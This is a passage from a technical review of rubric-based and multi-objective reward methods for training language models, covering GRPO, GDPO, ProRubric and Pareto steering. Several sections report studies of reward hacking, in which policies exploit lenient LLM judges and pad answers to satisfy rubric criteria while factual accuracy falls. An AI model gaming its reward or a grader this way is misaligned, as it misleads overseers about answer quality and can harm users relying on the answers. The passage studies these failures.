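| Grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
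| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer improved on direct grading about as much as giving it a rubric did. The weakest rubric method and the reference grade scored practically the same, at 32.0% and 31.7%, although Gunjal and colleagues say the rubric method was significantly better. The rubrics clearly helped more when their writer had seen a good answer.

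Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and those from a 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as those from a 72-billion-parameter one. In another set of runs, rubrics with all four kinds of criteria led to a score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for those with only the essential criteria. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, so the hand-set priorities weren't helping.

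Rubrics also made weaker judges more useful. Across judges of various sizes, policies scored 22.0% to 25.4% when trained on direct grades and 25.0% to 27.9% when trained with rubrics.

### A harm that no criterion covers

If the answer about bicarbonate also said, "To save time, run it through the same line as the calcium infusion," that advice would be dangerous because bicarbonate and calcium can form solid particles when they mix. No criterion mentions this, so every verdict would stay the same and the explicit reward would still be 0.81. The rubric is an incomplete proxy of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed. With implicit aggregation, the judge might lower its rating, but only if it detects the danger and looks beyond the listed criteria.

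The most direct remedy is a pitfall criterion about mixing the two drugs, but someone has to think of it before training. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

Another remedy is to revise the rubric during training, as new mistakes appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this by comparing pairs of answers and deriving new criteria from their differences, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). If only one answer recommends the shared line, the comparison could produce a criterion about it. The model making the comparison still has to identify the advice as dangerous.

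*Chasing the Tail* (2025) focuses on strong answers because reward errors do the most damage among the highest-scoring answers. Once a policy often meets every criterion in a rubric, the rubric can't distinguish an excellent answer from a good one. Comparing two strong answers can reveal a new criterion that distinguishes them.

*RubricArmor* (2026) looks for these gaps by attacking the rubric with poor answers. In its examples, such answers earned full reward from rubrics that a language model had written directly from the question. Adding a missing factual check or defining a vague term closed the gap.

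### Errors by the judge

A good rubric doesn't help if the judge misapplies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy gains from such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts.

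On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both. When GPT-4o-mini erred, it usually gave credit that the panel would have withheld.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of what the policy appeared to be learning was spurious. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

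HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other policy was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as giving a dose without the required time limit. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

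Strong judges also mark criteria as unmet when the answer meets them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that correctly explained a filter for copied code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the answer didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard, even though the criterion didn't require that.

Only some judging errors distort training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. If the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. A bias toward longer answers remains after the subtraction, and the policy can exploit it.

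*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same distinction to detect hacking. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger judge score the policy's answers. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. The method tries to limit hacking by leaving out random criteria during training.

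### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Better judging doesn't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

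Without the rubric, ratings on a 1-to-7 scale rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. Criteria for including a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting made up 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria for being correct or avoiding something undesirable made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Its answers also became longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and that they ran each configuration only once.

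*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributed much of it to the weighted sum. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find. These criteria were not used in training. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation.

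The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

### Criteria that have to hold together

Adding a criterion for a specific harm may not deter a policy if the criteria are simply added up, because credit for other details can make up for the lost points. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric gains a pitfall with a weight of 0.9 for advising the shared line, which brings the total weight to 6.2. The original safe answer, which leaves out the patient's blood values and the severity of his acidosis, now gets 5.2/6.2, or 0.84. An answer that recommends the shared line but includes both details gets 5.3/6.2,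 or 0.85.

The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is their total weight. In the example, one group could hold the four criteria about treatment (dose, reason for a partial dose, overcorrection and the shared line), with a weight of 3.5. The other four, about the calculation and the patient's condition, weigh 2.7. The dangerous answer fails the treatment group and gets 0.44. The safe answer fails the other group and gets 0.56, so it now wins, though it pays heavily for two minor omissions.

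Each group also has a failure clause describing something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The clause can catch faults that the original criteria don't mention, but a language model has to predict them in advance, as with pitfalls.

| Training reward, Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
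| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so aggregation is one cause of the problem. Shortening the answers barely helped. One overall rating from the judge worked as well as ProRubric, which is consistent with the advantage Gunjal and colleagues found for implicit aggregation. But an overall rating also lets the judge consider faults outside the rubric, so this result is also partly compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the criteria are incomplete.

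None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. The reward still sums across groups, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the original model's. A policy that only imitated a set of good answers scored 66.3, above the original model. An LLM judge, not clinicians, produced all of these scores.

With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell most in medicine, by 28.9 points on one common set of tests. It fell by 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges who saw no rubric also overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy's writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has no firm explanation for the difference but suggests that writing policies may work the extra material into the text, while medical policies tack it on.

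### Training on one group of criteria at a time

Most rubric methods, including ProRubric, still combine their separate verdicts into a single number for each answer. The verdicts make the reward easier to inspect, but GRPO uses only that number.

Lan and colleagues divide HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. They reward only one of these at each stage of training, which avoids weighting them against each other. They trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on the other 1,000. Alternating between them scored higher than using a weighted sum at all four model sizes, with 0.576 versus 0.556 for the smallest model and 0.788 versus 0.762 for the largest.

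Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to variance. Averaging several scores brings the results for good and mediocre answers closer together. If five equally weighted groups each have a variance of 0.18 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.108. Lan and colleagues measured 0.10 for the combined reward and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate groups.

But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the gaps, so the benefit may come from the order of the stages. With a 4-billion-parameter model, choosing each stage by a short trial run raised the score from 0.712 to 0.746, even though every group still got the same number of stages. Within each stage, the policy receives only one number per answer. Since the test was HealthBench's own rubric score, a higher result doesn't rule out the kind of decline in appropriateness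 that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found.

### Dense grades and dense rewards

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), of the investment company Vanguard, use "dense" to mean finely graded. Their policy rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria. A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2:

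$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.35\,\frac{s_{\text{intent}}}{2} + 0.25\,\frac{s_{\text{entities}}}{2} + 0.25\,\frac{s_{\text{specificity}}}{2} + 0.15\,\frac{s_{\text{form}}}{2}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 give 0.75. The method then averages this with a measure of how well the search worked, which gets most of the weight. The policy still receives one number for the whole rewrite, not rewards at points within it.

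Graded values do help GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which all the rewards are equal. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, a yes-or-no reward gives the whole group the same value with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each answer to a hard prompt has a $p = 0.1$ chance of being correct, there is a 43% chance that all eight answers in a group fail and get the same yes-or-no reward. Bansal and colleagues found that, before training, only 6.5% of groups had any variation in reward under a yes-or-no reward, compared with 41.4% under a graded search reward and 44.6% with the expert criteria added.

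| Training reward | Answer found in the top three documents |
|---|---|
| None (the user's own question) | 71.9% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and expert criteria | 74.0% |

The headline gain of 6 points is over the yes-or-no reward, which made searches worse than leaving the question unedited. Finer grades alone only brought the policy back to the level of the unedited question. The expert criteria added about 2 points, and two judges not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher. The test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the search reward checks whether documents contain those answers, so the result is weak evidence about tasks without a checkable answer.

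Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, do provide a signal at every token. They noticed that a model scores 31 to 46 points higher on a rubric when it can read the rubric before answering. So they keep a frozen copy of the model that sees the rubric, the teacher, and train another copy that doesn't, the student. The student writes an answer, and training brings its prediction at each token closer to the teacher's:

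$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $C$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The method needs no judge during training, while the GRPO baseline made about a million judge calls on the medical prompts.

Across four models, it raised medical scores by 6.1 points on average and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. GRPO's judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, and GRPO did better in some settings with a stronger judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a similar method with a smaller budget for generating answers and found that it lowered the average score across seven benchmarks. This kind of training also doesn't teach the student to avoid a harm that the rubric leaves out, unless the teacher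 already avoids it.

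## GDPO and training one model on several rewards

A developer can score correctness, format and length separately and still lose the distinctions in training, because GRPO gives each answer only one advantage. Developers usually add up the rewards and normalize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) showed in *GDPO* that very different combinations of rewards can then lead to the same update. Their method normalizes each reward separately before adding them.

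### Adding first or normalizing first

Suppose a policy writes two answers to a prompt, and each answer earns 1 point for each of two criteria it meets. The worse answer meets neither. If the better answer meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If it meets both, they are 0 and 2.

| Method | Totals of 0 and 1 | Totals of 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the total | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
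| Each reward normalized, then added | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

The better answer's lead doubles in the second case, but so does the standard deviation, and GRPO divides one by the other. Separate normalization gives ±0.71 for every criterion that separates the two answers and 0 for a criterion that doesn't. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. The version in the earlier GRPO examples would give ±1 and ±2.)

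In general, GDPO applies GRPO's formula to each reward $k$ separately and adds the results with weights $w_k$. It then normalizes these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. If the batch held only the two groups above, the final advantages would be about ±0.55 and ±1.10, so the second prompt would still have twice the influence of the first.

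*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, shows that GRPO gives two answers in a group the same advantage whenever their weighted sums of rewards are equal, however different their separate scores. GDPO usually gives such answers different advantages, but not always. Suppose two of three answers meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second. With equal weights, the two normalized rewards cancel exactly, and all three answers get an advantage of 0. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' suggestion that GDPO would give such a group nonzero advantages.

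Normalizing each reward separately also changes how much each criterion counts. In a group of 16 answers, if half meet a criterion, those answers score 1.9 points higher on it than the ones that miss it. If 15 of the 16 meet it, the gap is 4 points. Missing a criterion that almost every other answer meets therefore counts about twice as much, although no developer chose that weighting.

### Tool use, mathematics and code

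Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. For tool use, they trained small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples to call outside software, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. For code, the rewards covered the share of tests passed, length, and running without errors. The table shows some of the results, with AIME (a mathematics competition) and CodeContests as the tests for the last two tasks:

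| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
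| | Too long | 83.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten. GRPO was more accurate in four, and the two tied in one. GDPO did better overall, but less consistently than the paper claims. On AIME, both methods shortened answers but lost some accuracy, and GDPO lost less.

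The tool-use comparison between GRPO and GDPO changes the relative scale of the rewards as well as the training method. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate the total under GRPO. GDPO puts the two on the same scale. A developer could get part of that benefit by rescaling the format reward by hand, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a run in their main results.

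GRPO without its division by the standard deviation also distinguishes reward totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. When tested, this version reached 29.3% accuracy, and none of its answers had the correct format.

### When lower weights change nothing

In the mathematics runs, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. With either method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. For the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

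Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With GDPO, this condition raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the overlong share from 2.1% to 29.2%. On this test, the condition added slightly more accuracy than switching from GRPO to GDPO did. Changing the reward weights also had more predictable effects with the condition.

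### Replications and objections

*Two is better than one* (2026) tests more cleanly whether rewards should be normalized before or after they are added. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards that include the model's certainty about its own answers, in two runs with the same prompts, seeds and settings, and with the final advantages scaled to the same size. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalized separately and drifted down when they were added first. Umer and colleagues' experiments with the General Preference Model also suggested that separate normalization works better.

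*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on two rewards, a score for how much people like an image and a checklist for whether it matches the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) tested four GDPO variants, and none beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one number and made the secondary ones conditional on correctness. The paper attributes the plain version's result to treating its five rewards equally, which diluted the signal for correctness. Two of the other variants ran into crashes or memory problems, so these logs are weak evidence against the method. They do fit Liu and colleagues' own finding that putting all objectives on the same scale is a poor default when one matters most.

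Another objection, raised in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), is that GDPO leaves the correlations between rewards in place, so rewards that move together reinforce each other. Suppose a developer normalizes scores for helpfulness, correctness and tone, with tone unrelated to the other two. If helpfulness and correctness had the correlation of 0.943 found in HelpSteer2's ratings, each would have a covariance of 1.94 with the total, compared with 1 for tone, so two near copies of one judgment would count almost double. *CorrGRPO* (2026) offers a correction for correlation that can be used with GDPO, but in that setting it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, which doesn't reduce the double counting.

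### Shifting weight away from mastered objectives

GDPO keeps its weights fixed even when a policy has almost nothing left to gain on one reward. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. (This is another new team of Wang and colleagues.) If $s_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the batch, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the new weight is

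$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO. Suppose format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.3, with equal starting weights and $\gamma = 0.75$. The weights become 0.11 and 0.77. An answer with a normalized advantage of +1.5 for format and −1 for correctness has a total of +0.5 under GDPO, so training makes it more likely. With the new weights, the total is −0.61, and training makes it less likely.

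Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on a single training run. Answers exceeded the length limit slightly more often in 10 of the 15. On coding tasks, the pass rate improved on three of four benchmarks.

The most informative test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, several training runs per method, and a length reward that began to fall after 1,024 tokens:

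| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW, which weights rewards by their variability | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO shortened answers far more than the others and lost accuracy. The saturation-aware policy kept its accuracy while cutting answers to 39% of their original length. Its lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the two may be equally good. Wang and colleagues also list GRPO at 33.2%, but that run had an extra format reward and a KL penalty inside its reward, so the result isn't directly comparable.

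The method assumes that any distance from the maximum is room for improvement, so a strict judge who never gives full marks, or a faulty one, would keep a reward's weight needlessly high. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this problem by setting the length reward to zero for a random share of answers. With 10% corrupted, little changed. With 30% corrupted, correctness was 2.1 points lower for the saturation-aware method at $\gamma = 0.75$ and 5.9 points lower for GDPO. Without corruption, training had gained about 10 to 12 points. Again, each figure comes from one run.

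A high average can also be misleading when the rare failures are the ones that matter. If 99% of answers get full marks for safety and the rest get 0, the weight on safety falls to 3% of its starting value at $\gamma = 0.75$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require the policy to keep what it has already learned. A limit like the one in Safe RLHF would suit this kind of reward better.

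### Using the reward model's internal features

All these methods start from finished scores. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) also uses the reward model's internal features, the long list of numbers it computes just before it outputs a score, to adjust the scores within each GRPO group. These features can be clearly different for two answers that get the same score.

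They first measure how similar each pair of answers is in the reward model's features. The similarity $K_{ij}$ is near 1 for almost identical features and near 0 for distant ones. The adjusted scores $\tilde{r}$ are the values of $x$ that minimize

$$\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The first term keeps each score near the original $r_i$, and the second pulls the scores of similar answers together. Suppose answers A, B and C score 2, 0 and 0, A and B have nearly the same features, and C is unlike either. With $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted scores are 1.33, 0.67 and 0. B now ranks above C, on the assumption that when two similar answers get different scores, one of the scores is probably wrong.

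Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct against an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Qwen policy's length-controlled win rate was 42.9% with the adjustment and 36.3% with ordinary GRPO. For Llama, the figures were 37.6% and 34.9%. The adjustment also helped with two other training algorithms.

One control pulls every score toward the group average by the same proportion. GRPO's normalization cancels that change, so for GRPO this control is a second ordinary run, which scored 36.4%. The tests of the features are much better evidence. Shuffling the features among the answers lowered results below those of ordinary GRPO. Features from the policy helped somewhat, but less than those from the reward model. This suggests that the reward model's features contain information about preferences that its score leaves out.

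The adjustment can also hide an important difference. Two versions of the rice answer that differ only in the false sentence about reheating may have very similar features, so if the reward model scored the false one lower, smoothing would narrow the gap. The features also have no names, so a developer can't ask for more accuracy or less verbosity.

### Policies for different trade-offs

GDPO and its successors each produce one policy, with one trade-off between the rewards. Other methods aim to produce a range of policies along the Pareto front, where improving one score means lowering another. If three policies score (0.9, 0.4), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6) for helpfulness and harmlessness, the first two form the front, because the second beats the third on both scores. Choosing between those two requires deciding how much helpfulness matters relative to harmlessness.

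Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, get the range by averaging models. A developer trains one copy of the same starting model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

With two rewards, two training runs are enough to produce every mixture, and changing $\lambda$ takes almost no compute. In summarization and other tasks, the mixtures came close to the reward trade-offs that Ramé and colleagues got by training a new policy for each weighting.

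Multi-objective DPO, from Zhou and colleagues, changes the DPO loss instead. It trains on preference pairs for one objective and uses reward models for the others. For safety pairs and a helpfulness reward $r_h$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_s}\Big[\beta\,\Delta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - w_h\,\Delta r_h\Big]\right)$$

where $\Delta$ means the value for the safer answer minus the value for the other. Suppose the safer answer is 2 points less helpful and training has just begun, so the first term in the brackets is 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the loss is 0.13, and training hardly pushes toward the safer answer. With 0.8 on safety, the loss is 0.47 and the push is stronger. Zhou and colleagues reported fronts at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, for about a third of the computation. Each weighting still needs its own training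 run.

Directional Preference Alignment (2024), which shares several authors with ArmoRM, trains one policy for all weightings of the rewards. The prompt states the user's preference as a direction, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. An answer's score is the weighted sum of its ratings, so one rated 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity scores 1.4, while a shorter one rated 3.5 and 1 scores 2.2. In training, the policy writes several answers and learns to imitate those that score best in the given direction. Any direction has a best available answer, whereas the target ratings that SteerLM asks users for may be impossible to meet together. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, users could trade helpfulness against length, and the results were competitive with DPO.

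### Objectives that pull in opposite directions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that much of the later work also uses a single policy that takes weights as input. They address a different problem, which arises within each training step. Every objective has a gradient, the direction of change that raises its loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. If two gradients conflict, a weighted sum can improve one objective while making the other worse.

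Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the quality loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the conciseness loss is (−0.6, 0.8). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is (0.68, 0.16). A small step against it lowers the quality loss at a rate of 0.68 but raises the conciseness loss at 0.28.

Chen and colleagues build on conflict-averse gradient descent, an earlier method that searches near the weighted sum for the direction that makes the smallest improvement across objectives as large as possible. If the correction to the weighted sum can be up to half its length, the best direction is (0.47, 0.44), and both losses fall, at rates of 0.47 for quality and 0.07 for conciseness.

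The correction can go too far toward an objective that the user considers minor, so Chen and colleagues cap each objective's share of it at the user's weight. Suppose the user gives conciseness a weight of 0.2, and the correction puts 0.3 on quality and 0.7 on conciseness. The cap reduces conciseness to 0.2, so quality makes up 60% of the correction, and the method rescales the result to its full length. Each objective uses its own preference pairs and a DPO loss, so the method needs no reward model.

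They prove that training approaches Pareto-critical points, where no small change improves every objective at once. The ordinary weighted loss also stops improving at these points, so the theorem doesn't show that the method reaches any point a weighted sum couldn't, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

One experiment used about 93,000 pairs of summaries and counted the shorter summary in each pair as the more concise. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the pairs. When preference and conciseness had unequal weights, two rival methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while the new method improved both. The experiment measured how well the models distinguished between existing summaries, not the quality of new ones. On safety prompts, GPT-5.1 compared new answers under instructions to put harmlessness first. With equal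 weights, the new method won between 47% and 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method.

### Who sets the weights

In most of these methods, the developer chooses the weights before training. Some also adjust them using the data, as ArmoRM's network does for each prompt. But neither a reward's variability nor its distance from the maximum measures how much people care about the quality being scored.

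Users know best whether they want a short answer or a detailed one. They have a weaker claim to set the weight on harmlessness, because other people may bear the harm. To avoid misuse, Chen and colleagues released only the models that their tests found safe, so outsiders can't choose freely among all the trade-offs they trained. A reasonable division would leave length, tone and level of detail to the user, and have the developer set firm limits on harm to others, preferably with some outside input on those limits.

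Whoever chooses the weights also needs to know how they affect the model's behavior. Halving the weight on length barely changed the answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so a user who adjusted such a control to express a preference would have seen little difference. Developers can test for this by measuring the model's behavior at several settings before they offer the control.

A larger objection is that steering only trades off the objectives on the list. A user who can choose between a warm answer about cooked rice and a brief one may get the false claim about reheating at every setting. If neither training reward measures accuracy, there is no reason to expect an average of the two models to be accurate. Pushing the front outward can even make answers worse if, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the gains in warmth and brevity come from reducing accuracy. A plot of warmth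 and brevity scores would show the gains but not the lost accuracy.
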